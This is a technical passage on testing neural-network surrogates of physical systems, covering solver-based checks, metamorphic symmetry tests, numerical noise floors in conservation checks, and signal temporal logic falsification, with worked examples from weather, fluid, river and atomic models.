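With the referee, more of the improvement carried over to a second model, so it is more likely to reflect a real correction to the starting state. Vonich and Hakim caution that the two networks may share errors, and they are now less sure that their earlier result shows the atmosphere is predictable for 30 days. Tiny differences also don't grow quickly at first in the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather they used, as they do in the real atmosphere, so it can't show whether the real atmosphere would have spoiled these forecasts sooner.

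### Testing the response

A physics-based solver is a better referee, because its sensitivity does not come from the same training data. The test compares R_N with R_S:

1. Run the network and the solver from both the original state and the altered one, and calculate the two responses.
2. Repeat this with random changes of the same size and similar smoothness. This gives the ordinary growth of differences in each model.
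3. Compare the responses early, before the differences reach their natural limit. For longer forecasts, compare averages over many runs with slightly different starts.
4. If the network and the solver disagree, try a second solver, since the first may be wrong.

If the network responds strongly and the solvers do not, the network has learned a false sensitivity. If they all respond strongly in the same way, the search has found a real instability of the atmosphere. If the solvers respond strongly and the network does not, the network has missed a real instability.

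The altered state may need converting to the solver's grid, and the solver may require variables that the network doesn't use. If the tester handles both starting states the same way, most of the conversion error cancels when one run is subtracted from the other. An unbalanced change is still a problem because the solver may quickly turn it into gravity waves while the network treats it as real weather. The two then differ on a state that the atmosphere could never have been in, so the change has to pass a balance check first. For each forecast that Imgrund and colleagues fabricated, the basic comparison would take only two solver runs, each covering two days.

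## Testing symmetries by comparing related runs

A symmetry test needs two runs of the network but no solver. For example, rotating the ring of four cells by one place should rotate the prediction by one place and change nothing else.

Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. They run a program on two or more related inputs and check a rule that links the correct outputs, called a metamorphic relation, without knowing any of those outputs. Hiremath, Claus and colleagues (2020), in *Automated identification of metamorphic test scenarios for an ocean-modeling application*, write the rule as

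f(g(X)) = h(f(X))

where f is the program, X the original input, g a change to the input and h the matching change to the output. The rule need not be an equation, as Adigun, Eisele and Felderer (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*, point out. If a shopper searches an online store and then limits the search to one region, the second list of products must be part of the first.

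For a symmetry, g and h are the same transformation T, and the test has four steps:

1. Run the network on the original input u.
2. Transform the input and run the network on Tu.
3. Undo the transformation on the second output.
4. Measure the difference from the first output, V = ‖T⁻¹N(Tu) − N(u)‖.

Suppose a network for the decaying ring multiplies the first three cells by the correct factor, 0.905, but the fourth by 0.92. For (1, 2, 3, 2), it predicts (0.905, 1.81, 2.715, 1.84). Turning the input by one place gives (2, 1, 2, 3), for which the network predicts (1.81, 0.905, 1.81, 2.76). Turning this prediction back gives (0.905, 1.81, 2.76, 1.81). The two predictions differ by 0.045 in the third cell and 0.03 in the fourth, so V is 0.054.

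The correct outputs would agree exactly, so V can't exceed the sum of the two errors, and the larger error must be at least V/2, or 0.027. (The actual errors are 0.03 and 0.045.) The test doesn't show which prediction is worse. It also misses any mistake that has the same symmetry as the ring, such as multiplying every cell by 0.92.

### When each relation applies

| Relation | Change to the input | Expected output | When it does not apply |
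|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Move the state along the domain | Moves by the same distance | The domain has fixed walls or varied terrain |
| Reflection | Mirror the state and the boundaries | The mirror image | A current or the Earth's rotation keeps its old direction |
| Rotation | Turn the state and the boundaries | Turns by the same angle | Gravity still points the old way |
| Change of units | Convert every quantity | The same state in the new units | The network has absorbed a constant, such as a viscosity, that nobody can convert |
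| Dynamic similarity | Halve all lengths and double all speeds | The same pattern, with doubled speeds | Another effect matters, such as compressibility |
| Relabelling | Renumber the mesh nodes and their connections | The same values under the new numbers | The order carries information, as in a time series |
| Splitting a run | Replace one long run with two short ones | The same final state | Outside conditions change and the second run restarts the clock |

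Dynamic similarity relies on the Reynolds number, UL/ν, where U is the speed of the flow, L the size of the obstacle and ν the viscosity. Two incompressible flows with the same geometry and the same Reynolds number have the same pattern. Halving the size and doubling the speed leaves the Reynolds number unchanged but makes everything happen four times as fast, so one step of the network on the small flow corresponds to four steps on the large one.

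Splitting a run is most useful for testing networks that take the time step's length as an input. On the decaying ring, two steps should multiply each cell by 0.905² = 0.819, and so should one step twice as long. A network that always takes the same step passes this test automatically unless its code has a bug.

Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, test networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. In one test, they run a simulation forward, reverse all the velocities, run it for the same number of steps and measure how far the atoms end up from where they started. This test is valid only for systems without friction, so it would be unfair for a viscous fluid. In another test, they push one atom slightly and measure the change in force on a second, then push the second and measure the change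 in force on the first. The two changes must be equal if the forces come from a single energy function.

Some networks obey a relation by design. Shifting a field on a ring multiplies each Fourier coefficient by a phase factor, so an FNO layer gives the same result whether the shift comes before or after it. An FNO that also receives each cell's position as an input can lose this property. In *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, Li and colleagues tested six small FNOs on four periodic cases each. All 24 comparisons passed, with relative differences below 10⁻⁵. They did not run this test on a domain with fixed values at its ends, because shifting the state there creates a different problem.

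### Rules for admitting a relation

Li and colleagues admit a relation only if it meets four conditions:

1. It has a basis in the physics or in how the software represents the state.
2. The transformation's preconditions hold for this input.
3. The boundary conditions still make sense after the transformation, and the tester can map the output back.
4. The tolerance is larger than the numerical floor of the measurement.

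Plausible relations often fail these conditions. Three language models proposed 25 candidate relations without seeing the rules. A panel of other models kept 4, downgraded 2 to approximate stress tests, rejected 13, and deferred 6 for lack of evidence. These counts are only a rough guide because the panel also consisted of language models.

An admitted test can end in one of six verdicts:

- **Pass:** the relation holds within the tolerance.
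- **Fail:** the network breaks the relation on an input to which it applies.
- **Skip:** a precondition is missing.
- **Out of domain:** the transformation produced a case to which the relation does not apply.
- **Numerical-tolerance issue:** the result depends on the threshold or the resolution.
- **Inconclusive:** there is too little evidence to decide.

To choose between them, Li and colleagues count a violation against the network only if it is large and the transformed case lies inside the relation's domain or only slightly outside it.

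### Cylinder and airfoil flows

The main test case was a MeshGraphNets model of flow around a cylinder. Renumbering the mesh nodes produced a relative difference of exactly zero. Each node sums the messages from its neighbors regardless of how the nodes are numbered, so this test mainly checks the surrounding code rather than the physics.

The reflection test was harder to set up because the cylinder in the real mesh sits 7.2 mm off-center, and some mirrored nodes land about one edge length from the nearest actual node. Li and colleagues considered exact reflection out of domain and ran only an approximate stress test, matching each mirrored node to its nearest neighbor. The median relative difference was 0.74, about four times what they attributed to the poor match between nodes. They did not treat this as proof of a fault, because the network could have amplified the mismatch.

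To settle the question, they built an artificial channel whose mesh is its own mirror image. In the pilot, the relative difference between the two runs was 1.10, larger than the prediction itself. They then ran six trained versions of the network on three inputs each, and all 18 tests failed. A different type of network, without message passing, also failed on all three of its inputs.

On real trajectories, the pilot network's median error after one step was about 2%. By the V/2 rule, a difference of 1.10 means an error of at least about 55% on one of the two mirrored inputs, so the network's low error did not carry over to the artificial channel. That channel has no cylinder, though, and is unlike anything in the training data. The 2% and 55% may also refer to different quantities. Li and colleagues measured the one-step error on the whole velocity field, but in a related experiment they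 applied the reflection test to the predicted change over one step. If they did so here too, a 110% difference in a small change could be small relative to the velocity.

A simpler test would avoid the artificial channel. A cylinder 7.2 mm above the center line is the mirror image of one 7.2 mm below it, so the tester can mirror the mesh along with the flow and compare the predictions for each node across the two runs. This requires neither a centered cylinder nor matching pairs of nodes within a mesh. The symmetry would hold exactly for every real mesh in the test set, so the test would show how badly the network breaks it on ordinary inputs.

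Li and colleagues then applied the same four conditions to air flowing past an airfoil at close to the speed of sound. They rejected the volume balance for incompressible fluids (∇·u = 0) because the density varies across the field by a median factor of 2.25. They also rejected reflection because the wing meets the air at an angle. A tester who reused the relations from the cylinder test would have counted violations of either one as network errors, even though the real flow violates both.

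### Expected responses in river models

Many fields have few exact symmetries to test, but experts know which way a prediction should move when an input changes. *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models* (Reichert, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested three models that predict from the weather how much water flows out of a river basin. One was an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from day to day, trained on 671 basins in the United States. The other two were conventional models that treat a basin as a set of connected reservoirs. The tests covered twelve basins where all three models fitted the measurements well.

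The first test raised all rainfall by 10%, and every model predicted more runoff, as expected. The second raised the temperature by 1°C without changing the rainfall. In warm, low-lying basins, this should reduce runoff because more water evaporates. Both conventional models predicted a reduction, but the LSTM often predicted an increase, especially during floods.

Reichert and colleagues acknowledge that the conventional models provide only weak support for the expectation, because both are based on the same expert knowledge. The LSTM might have learned something from other basins that the experts had missed. To check, Reichert and colleagues retrained it on only the lower-lying basins. The response was still implausible with the 515 basins below 1,000 m or the 361 below 500 m, but became mostly negative with the 211 below 300 m. All versions fitted the measured flows well but predicted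 effects in different directions, so some of them must be wrong, regardless of what the experts believe. One possible explanation is that warmth raises runoff in mountain basins by melting snow, and the LSTM applied this pattern to basins without snow.

In the high basins, all the models responded in the expected direction, but the LSTM's response to rain was considerably smaller. A test that checks only the direction of a response can't show which model's response is the right size.

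Earlier work on German floods also found that models that fit the data well do not always respond plausibly to changed inputs. In *Reliability Assessment of Machine Learning Models in Hydrological Predictions Through Metamorphic Testing* (2021), Yang and Chui report no correlation between a model's accuracy and the consistency of its predictions. *Consistent with knowledge or consistent with observation?* (2021), a conference abstract, reports that many flood models failed to predict higher peaks with heavier rain when the inputs differed from the observed data.

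Hydrologists still disagree about using LSTMs to study climate change. Martel, Brissette and colleagues (2025) make a case for them in *Assessing the adequacy of traditional hydrological models for climate change impact studies*. Ley, Bormann and Casper (2025) conclude that LSTMs need physical restrictions to behave plausibly in climates outside their training data. In a doctoral thesis on the Ems river basin, Ley-Lützenkirchen (2025) found that an LSTM represented soil moisture realistically but gave no robust signal of how climate change would alter the river's flow.

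### The Lie derivative

A rotation test gives one number for each angle, and the tester has to choose the angles. For symmetries that come in arbitrarily small steps, the Lie derivative avoids this choice. It is the rate at which the violation appears as the transformation begins. If T_ε shifts or turns the input by a small amount ε, it is

L(u) = d/dε [T_ε⁻¹ N(T_ε u)] at ε = 0

If a network respects the symmetry, the expression in brackets doesn't depend on ε, so L is zero. If L is zero for every input, the network also respects every larger shift or rotation, because each is made up of small ones. Reflections and relabelling have no small version, so this method can't test them.

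For example, a network on a continuous ring, with positions x from 0 to 2π, might multiply the concentration at x by 0.905 + 0.01 sin x. Shifting the input by ε, running the network and shifting back gives (0.905 + 0.01 sin(x + ε)) u(x). The derivative with respect to ε at ε = 0 is L(u) = 0.01 cos x · u(x), which reaches 0.02 per radian when the concentration is 2 everywhere. Shifting by half the ring changes the prediction by up to 0.04, but shifting all the way round changes nothing, so a test that used only the full shift would miss the fault that L detects. However, L describes the network only near one input, and it can be zero there even if the network fails after a larger shift.

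For a molecule, the Lie derivative of the energy under rotation is a familiar physical quantity. When the molecule turns about an axis n, its predicted energy changes at the rate

dE/dε = −n · Σ rᵢ × Fᵢ

where rᵢ is the position of atom i and Fᵢ the force on it. The sum is the total torque. A molecule alone in empty space should feel none, so any torque that the network predicts is a violation.

### Is an approximate symmetry good enough?

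A network that has learned a symmetry from data obeys it only approximately, but this may be enough. The violation V can't exceed the sum of the errors on the original and transformed inputs, so it must be small if the network is accurate on both. Building the symmetry in might then only make the network slower or less flexible. But low average error doesn't guarantee accuracy on both inputs, and small errors in the same direction can add up over a long simulation.

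The best evidence comes from simulations of atoms. Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2024), in *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning*, studied PET, a network with no built-in rotational symmetry. They trained it on 1,593 arrangements of liquid water, randomly rotating each one every time they used it.

In a simulation of 512 water molecules, the missing rotational symmetry had no measurable effect. The molecules pointed equally in all directions, and they diffused and turned at the same rates as when Langer and colleagues averaged each prediction over 36 orientations. In ice, where forces were around 1 eV/Å, averaging changed them by less than a thousandth of that.

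A single molecule in empty space was a harder case, because the network had trained only on liquid water. The simulation stayed stable, but the false torque made the molecule's axis of rotation drift slowly, and some orientations became slightly more likely than others. Averaging over orientations greatly reduced both effects. Turning the whole system at random before each step takes less computation, and it makes the errors point in different directions and partly cancel. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) instead adds a term to the training objective that pushes an ordinary transformer towards rotational symmetry.

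How well a network can learn a symmetry depends on the symmetry. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimate how many transformed copies of a structure a network would have to be trained on. They assume that the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 Å and that neighbors matter up to 4 Å away.

| Symmetry | Copies needed |
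|---|---|
| Inversion (every position reversed through a point) | 2 |
| Rotation | about 20,000 |
| Translation in a repeating cell 10 Å wide | about 1,000,000 |
| Relabelling 30 neighbors | 30!, or about 3 × 10³² |

A model can learn rotational symmetry from a large dataset, which already contains similar arrangements at many angles, but symmetry under relabelling has to be built in. By the same reasoning, adding one mirrored copy of each training run might have greatly reduced the reflection failures in MeshGraphNets.

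Bigi and colleagues, from the same laboratory as Langer and colleagues, trained larger versions of PET and report that networks without built-in symmetry can be faster and more accurate with enough data. The side effects they describe are mostly manageable. For example, a crystal can settle into a slightly distorted shape, so software that classifies crystals by symmetry may need a looser threshold to recognize it.

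Hänseroth and Dreßler apply a stricter standard. They ran fourteen checks on 64 pretrained networks and converted each violation d into a score, exp(−d/λ), where λ is a scale chosen for each check. In the rotation check, networks with built-in symmetry violate it only by rounding error, while networks that learned the symmetry from data violate it more. But a violation of only five times λ gives a score below 0.01, so a score near zero doesn't establish that the violation is large enough to spoil a simulation. The rotation check also uses a small isolated cluster of atoms, which is closer to Langer and colleagues' single molecule than to their liquid, so a low score would not contradict their results for liquid water.

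Some broken symmetries do have lasting effects. Many networks build in rotational symmetry but not reflection symmetry. In certain crystals, mirror symmetry rules out a sideways (shear) stress that such a network may still predict. Hänseroth and Dreßler explain that if the simulation lets the crystal change shape, this false stress slowly pushes the crystal's angles away from their correct values. Averaging the stress over the crystal and its mirror image removes the problem but doubles the computation.

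Exact symmetry can also be the wrong target. Nabat, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning broken symmetries with approximate invariance* that measured data may lack a symmetry of the underlying physics because the detector is uneven. A network that predicts what the detector records should then not be perfectly symmetric, and a symmetry test would wrongly count its asymmetry as an error.

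Langer and colleagues warn that no amount of testing can rule out adversarial examples on which a network without exact symmetry makes "grossly unphysical predictions". Their simulations visited only states produced by ordinary thermal motion, and Hänseroth and Dreßler chose their rotations at random. A gradient search could look for adversarial examples directly by maximizing the predicted torque on an isolated molecule, with an energy penalty to keep its shape realistic. The correct torque is zero for every shape, so any torque the search found would be entirely error.

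## Telling a broken law from numerical noise

A program that checks a prediction for the ring of four cells might find that 0.0000003 of the substance is missing. The network may have broken the conservation law, or the computer may have rounded the numbers. The numerical floor is the violation that the program reports for a correct solution. The tolerance has to be larger than this floor, or the program would reject correct predictions.

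| Source of false violations | How it arises | How to measure the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | The computer keeps only 7 or 16 digits of each number | Repeat the calculation in higher precision |
| The measuring operator | A formula estimates derivatives from values at grid points | Apply it to a field that obeys the law exactly |
| The reference solver | Its finite steps let totals drift | Shorten the steps and see how much drift disappears |
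| Unrecorded boundary flow | Substance enters or leaves between saved frames | Check the solver's own balance, then save frames more often |
| Training data | The network learned from fields that already broke the law | Run the check on the training data |

### Rounding, drift and missing flows

Neural networks usually calculate in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. Near the ring's correct total of 7.24, neighboring single-precision numbers are about 0.0000005 apart, so rounding could easily explain the missing substance. Errors can build up on larger grids, and adding the cells of a 256 × 256 grid one after another could change the total by 0.4% in the worst case, although a typical error would be a few hundred times smaller.

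A solver's drift can be much larger than rounding error. For example, the energy of a mass on a frictionless spring should stay constant. The simplest time-stepping rule treats the speed and the force as constant during each step. If the mass and the spring's stiffness are both 1, this rule multiplies the energy by 1 + h² at every step of length h. Over one unit of time, the energy grows by about 10% with h = 0.1 and by about 1% with h = 0.01. A real source of energy would add to the total however short the steps were, so drift that shrinks with the step must come from the time-stepping. A network trained on data from the longer step may reproduce the drift along with the motion. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) found that drift from the time-stepping also set a limit in its tests of Acrobot, a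 simulated two-link pendulum.

*SEAM* (2026) describes a way to track drift while a solver runs. After each step, a solver for Burgers' equation compares the change in the total with the flow through the boundary. If the two differ by more than a tolerance, the solver spreads a correction evenly over the region. The running sum of the corrections indicates how much drift the solver has removed.

This comparison needs a complete record of the boundary flow. Suppose 0.3 units of a substance enter a channel in a brief pulse between two saved frames. The boundary flow is zero in both frames, but the total in the channel has risen by 0.3, so even a perfect prediction shows a violation of 0.3. The solver can avoid this by saving the cumulative flow since the previous frame instead of the flow at the instant of each frame.

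### A law that a coarse mesh cannot test

In an incompressible fluid, as much flows into every point as flows out. The divergence is therefore zero:

∇·u = ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y = 0

where u and v are the velocities in the x and y directions. A pattern of swirls with u = sin x cos y and v = −cos x sin y satisfies this exactly. But if a program estimates each derivative from two points a distance h apart, it gets

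−((1 − cos h)/h) sin(x − y) ≈ −(h/2) sin(x − y)

With h = 0.1, the program computes a divergence of up to 0.05 for a field whose true divergence is zero, and halving h halves this error.

Li and colleagues admit a metamorphic relation only if its tolerance exceeds the numerical floor. In their cylinder-flow tests, this floor comes from the measuring operator, which treats the velocity as varying linearly within each triangle of the mesh and so makes errors wherever the velocity field curves. To measure these errors, they applied the operator to a formula for a divergence-free velocity field at nine mesh resolutions. The floor was almost proportional to the mesh spacing, with a fitted slope of 0.984 on a log-log plot (95% interval 0.975 to 0.992). For a mesh as coarse as the one the network uses, they calculated a floor of 1.337 from the curvature of the field and measured 1.343.

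The close match means the operator's error accounts for nearly all of the reading. A tolerance for this field would have to exceed 1.34, so a network that created fluid at a rate of 1 everywhere could pass. Reducing the floor by a factor of 100 would require a spacing 100 times finer, with about 10,000 times as many triangles. Li and colleagues therefore do not judge whether the network's velocity has zero divergence.

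The test compares the divergence of the predicted and reference fields, using the same operator on both. A network passes if the divergence of its predicted field is at most 1.5 times the reference's. All 162 comparisons passed, covering six trained networks, three trajectories and nine steps per trajectory. In the pilot, the two values differed by less than 1%.

This is weak evidence that the network conserves mass. The network adds a small change to a state that came from the solver, so most of the predicted field's divergence was already in the input. Even a network that predicted no change would probably pass. On the airfoil problem, where the correct law is the mass balance for a compressible fluid, networks trained on only six trajectories had a median ratio of 1.19, although their predictions were inaccurate.

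Li and colleagues also inserted ten faults into the cylinder-flow program. The divergence test caught two faults in the boundary values and a missing conversion of the output to physical units, with ratios from 3.8 to 10.6. It missed a fault that multiplied the network's output by a constant, even when the constant was 4.

The reference field may also break the law. Its divergence could come from the measuring operator, from how the solver enforces incompressibility, or from velocities that actually diverge, and Li and colleagues have not distinguished among these causes. If the velocities do diverge, a network could pass by reproducing that error.

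Li and colleagues report that conservation can be tested with a different operator, a finite-volume one, which adds up the flows through the faces of each cell. What leaves one cell enters the next, so the flows between cells cancel in the total.

### A floor for the FNOs

Li and colleagues could also distinguish a broken conservation law from numerical noise for the six small FNOs that had passed their translation test. Nothing crosses a boundary on a periodic domain, and checking the total requires only a sum over the cells, not a derivative. They used the drift in the finite-difference solver's total as the noise floor for each test case, and the totals in all 24 predictions drifted by more than that.

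The networks therefore held the total less steady than the solver did, but the count doesn't measure how large the violations were. If a solver keeps its total constant to within rounding, almost any network without a built-in conservation law will exceed the floor.

### Training data that break the law

A network trained to match a solver's fields will also tend to match their violations. *Data-driven modeling of shock physics by physics-informed MeshGraphNets* (2026) finds a nonzero residual in the solver's own fields, usually largest at shock fronts. This residual comes partly from solver artifacts and partly from the finite differences used to estimate it, so the training objective compares the network's residual with the solver's instead of with zero. *NeuroForge* (2026) identifies another cause of nonzero residuals in a test on airfoils, where the equation being checked omits a term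 for spatial changes in turbulent viscosity.

The tester needs a separate tolerance for each kind of region, because a single tolerance high enough for the shock front would also allow large violations in smooth regions.

Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026) argue in *Input-schema identifiability limits in physics-informed surrogates for mechanics-governed flow* that networks can inherit apparent mass conservation from their training data. They trained networks to predict the average blood velocity in 46 patients' aortas, keeping five for testing. They also trained the same architecture on an exact formula for pulsing flow in a straight tube. The table gives the average divergence, scaled by the flow speed and the distance between points, for the version whose input included the correct velocity.

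| Test data | Reference field | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' aortas | 0.0021 | 0.0027 |
| Straight tubes | about 0.0001 | about 0.1 |

The predictions seem to conserve mass about as well as the solver's fields for the aortas, but not for the tubes. Cieślak and Czyżewski conclude that the networks learned a pattern in the patient data rather than a physical law.

The paper's own check of its measuring method weakens the argument. The method fits a linear velocity field to each point's 16 nearest neighbors. On a swirling test field with zero divergence, it gave 0.01 without noise, 0.03 with 2% noise in the velocities and 0.12 with 10% noise. Both aorta values are below 0.01, so they can't show whether the network copied the solver's divergence or whether either field has any.

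The tube result is a real violation, since the same method gives only 0.0001 on the exact flow. The networks learned from divergence-free data, so they can't have inherited the violation, and ordinary prediction errors are a more likely cause. By Cieślak and Czyżewski's own figures, the tube reading is about equal to the floor for 10% noise, not ten times it as they state. Random velocity errors of 10% would therefore be enough to produce it, and the tube networks made larger errors, overestimating the speed by a factor of three to five.

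The floor in their figures also depends on the field. With no noise, the same method gives 0.01 for the swirling flow and 0.0001 for the straight tube, so a floor measured on one flow may be wrong for another.

### Setting a tolerance

The simplest way to account for all the sources of numerical noise together is to run the reference solver's output through the same check as the network's output, with the same grid, precision and saved frames. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael warn against applying a fixed threshold, because measurement noise increases the violations measured in a correct system. A threshold that works on clean data may therefore flag every noisy run.

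Their method instead compares the violations of the simulator under test with those of a trusted simulator. They cut each simulator's trajectories into 32 blocks, measure the violation in every block, and use a rank test to check whether violations tend to be larger in the simulator under test. Each additional law is another chance of a false alarm, so they tighten the threshold in proportion to the number of laws.

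Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael inserted fifteen faults into conventional simulators. Without measurement noise, the method identified the broken law every time, with no false alarms. But neighboring blocks of one trajectory resemble each other, so the test's reported confidence is too high. The researchers therefore also present a version that compares whole trajectories.

A violation above the floor may still be too small to matter. *Conservative Discrete Structure Stabilizes Autoregressive Rollouts* (2026) compares a plain network with a learned solver that conserves electric charge by construction. The charge error was about 10⁻¹⁴ for the learned solver and 0.005 for the plain network. Rounding can't explain an error of 0.005, but the plain network had the lower rollout error in the test with the deepest networks. The user therefore needs to know both the floor and the largest violation the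 application can accept. If the floor is higher, the check can't show whether the network is good enough.

Ratios to the floor can mislead when the floor is close to zero. In the simulation described in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, the energy of the matter did not change at all in 59% of 100,000 logged updates and never changed by more than 0.03%. A network's small random errors therefore produced an energy violation about 10 million times the solver's. The paper cautions against treating this as a physics violation that calls for a network with conservation built in. The simulation did collapse, but because the network's errors were thousands of times larger than the changes it had to predict.

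### Searches also find noise

A tolerance that works for one prediction can produce false alarms when a program checks thousands. Suppose the measured violation of a correct prediction varies with Gaussian noise, and the limit is three standard deviations above the mean. Each correct prediction then has a 0.00135 probability of exceeding the limit, so 10,000 independent ones would produce about 13 false alarms on average. Keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5% would require a limit of about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean for 10,000 predictions and 5.3 for a million.

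An optimizer makes the problem worse because it maximizes the measured violation, which includes the measurement error, and so it moves towards inputs where that error is large. In the swirling flow, the false divergence for h = 0.1 is at most 0.05. If the swirls are half as wide but just as fast, this maximum rises to 0.20, and at a quarter of the width it reaches 0.79. The true divergence is still zero. A search could therefore raise the score sixteenfold on a network that makes no errors, and the result would look like a serious failure when compared with a noise floor measured on wide swirls.

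The most direct remedy is to run the same search on the reference solver, with the same starting points, step sizes and number of runs. The largest violation it finds is the floor for the search on the network. In the example, this floor would be 0.79 instead of 0.05. A shorter search on the solver would take less compute, but it might set the floor too low. If the solver is too slow for any search, the tester can run it once on each input that the search on the network found and compare the two violations. If the solver's violation is just as large, the finding is not evidence against the network.

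Finer grids help separate measuring error from a real violation. Suppose the measured divergence at some point is 0.08 with a grid spacing of h = 0.1 and 0.055 with h = 0.05. If the measuring error is proportional to h, it has fallen from 0.05 to 0.025, and the true divergence is 0.03. This works well for networks that can predict values at any location, such as DeepONets. A MeshGraphNets model takes the mesh as part of its input, so refining the mesh may also change the prediction.

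If a violation disappears when the calculation is repeated in double precision, it came from rounding rather than from what the network learned. It may still matter to someone who uses the network in single precision.

Every finding also needs a second evaluation. If the noise is random, as with sensor readings or a diffusion model's samples, the tester can repeat the measurement with fresh noise. The chance that at least one of the 13 false alarms exceeds the limit again is about 2%. The second reading also gives a fairer estimate of a real violation's size, because the search selected the first one partly for its noise. A deterministic measurement error repeats exactly, so the tester has to change the measurement, for example by shifting the grid half a cell or using a different operator.

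## Physical limits written in temporal logic

Some physical limits concern the order and duration of events. For example, once the heating in an insulated tank stops, the total energy must not rise again. After a surge in a pipe, the pressure may have to return below a bound within ten seconds. To check such limits, a program needs the whole rollout and an exact statement of what must happen when.

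### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for these statements. It starts from inequalities about quantities that change over time, such as p ≤ 5 for a pressure p. The words "not", "and", "or" and "if" combine the inequalities, and three operators refer to time:

- **Always**, G[a,b] φ: the statement φ holds at every moment between a and b seconds from now.
- **Eventually**, F[a,b] φ: φ holds at some moment in that interval.
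- **Until**, φ U[a,b] ψ: ψ holds at some moment in the interval, and φ holds up to that moment.

With a bound of 5, the pressure limit is G F[0,10] (p ≤ 5). The pressure must be at or below 5 at least once in every ten-second window.

The energy limit is harder to write because, as Donzé and Maler (2010) point out in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, basic STL cannot directly compare a quantity's values at two different moments. The tester can instead add the rate of energy change, r, as another signal. If q is the heating power, the formula is G (q ≤ 0 → r ≤ 0).

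### Robustness values

A trace, meaning the recorded values of the signals over time, can satisfy a formula comfortably or only just. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, define a trace's robustness as its distance from the nearest trace with the opposite verdict. They also give recursive rules for a number ρ that never overstates this distance. Donzé and Maler use nearly the same rules:

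| Formula | Robustness value at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x(t)) |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | for each t′ in that range, take the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the lowest ρ(φ, ·) between t and t′, then choose the largest result |

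One such limit is the formula "energy is always at most 1.05 times its starting value". If the energies in a trace, relative to the starting value, are 1.00, 1.02, 1.04 and 1.07, the margins below the limit are 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 and −0.02. The robustness value of an "always" formula is the smallest margin, here −0.02, so the trace violates the formula. For a trace of 1.00, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.03, the smallest margin is +0.02, so the trace satisfies it.

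The pressure formula nests "eventually" inside "always". If the pressure is 4, 6, 7, 5.5 and 4 at five-second intervals, the margins below the limit of 5 are 1, −1, −2, −0.5 and 1. "Eventually" takes the largest margin in each ten-second window, giving 1, −0.5 and 1, and "always" takes the smallest of those. The formula's value is −0.5 because the pressure is still 0.5 above the limit ten seconds after the reading of 6.

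Donzé and Maler, crediting Fainekos and Pappas, state that if the value is r, changing every margin by less than |r| cannot change the verdict. The correct solution always satisfies a physical law, so a value of −0.02 means that the predicted energy is wrong by at least 0.02 at some step. Computing this lower limit on the error requires no solver. A positive value gives no such limit, because a prediction can satisfy the law and still be inaccurate.

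The robustness value also depends on the signal's magnitude rather than its timing, so a pressure that returns a second late can get the same value as one that never returns. Donzé and Maler therefore define a separate time robustness, which measures how far events could move earlier or later without changing whether the signal satisfies the formula. This measure would be useful for a network that predicts the right sequence of events but runs slightly slow.

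Between saved frames, a trace could break the limit without the check detecting it. Fainekos and Pappas derive conditions under which checking the samples also covers the continuous signal. In the energy example, a value of +0.02 is enough if the energy can't change by 0.02 or more between a frame and any moment before the next.

### Choosing the next input

Falsification is the search for an input that makes the robustness value negative. Suppose a network simulates a frictionless pendulum, and starting speeds of 1.0 and 1.2 m/s give values of +0.020 and +0.014 for the energy formula. A yes-or-no check would return "satisfied" both times. The robustness values also show that the margin shrinks by 0.03 for each extra m/s. A straight line through them reaches zero at about 1.67 m/s, so the optimizer tries 1.7 next. If the new value is still positive, it fits a better curve and tries again.

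S-TaLiRo and Breach, two toolboxes from around 2010, automated this loop for machines under software control, such as cars and aircraft. They represent an input that varies over time, such as throttle position, as a short list of control points and interpolate between them. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) describe successors to both toolboxes in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*. Ψ-TaLiRo is a Python version of S-TaLiRo, and ForeSee builds on Breach. Most of these tools treat the simulator as a black box, so a neural simulator could replace it.

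### Jumps and flat stretches

Each "smallest" or "largest" in the rules takes its value from a single moment, so the gradient is zero with respect to every other moment and jumps when a different moment becomes the worst. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives this as a reason many tools use gradient-free optimizers.

The alternative is to smooth the formula. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, replace the smallest of the values a₁, …, aₘ with

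−(1/k) log(e^(−k a₁) + … + e^(−k aₘ))

which gives every moment some weight and approaches the true minimum as k grows. The choice of k depends on the size of the margins. For the first energy trace, k = 200 gives −0.020, as it should, but k = 2 gives −0.68. For the second trace, which satisfies the formula, k = 2 gives −0.66, a false violation. The final verdict therefore has to come from the exact rules.

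Smoothing doesn't help when the signal itself changes in jumps, as a car's gear does, because a small change in the throttle usually leaves the value unchanged. CRLFal, a tool based on reinforcement learning, gives the search more guidance by rewarding it during a run, according to how much the behavior so far contributes to a violation.

### Clauses in different units

Suppose a formula requires the energy ratio to stay below 1.05 and the pressure to stay below 100,000 pascals. If the margins in a run are 0.02 and 3,000, the robustness value is the smaller of the two, 0.02. If the search then finds an input that brings the pressure within 30 pascals of its limit, the value is still 0.02, so it gives the optimizer no signal to continue in that direction.

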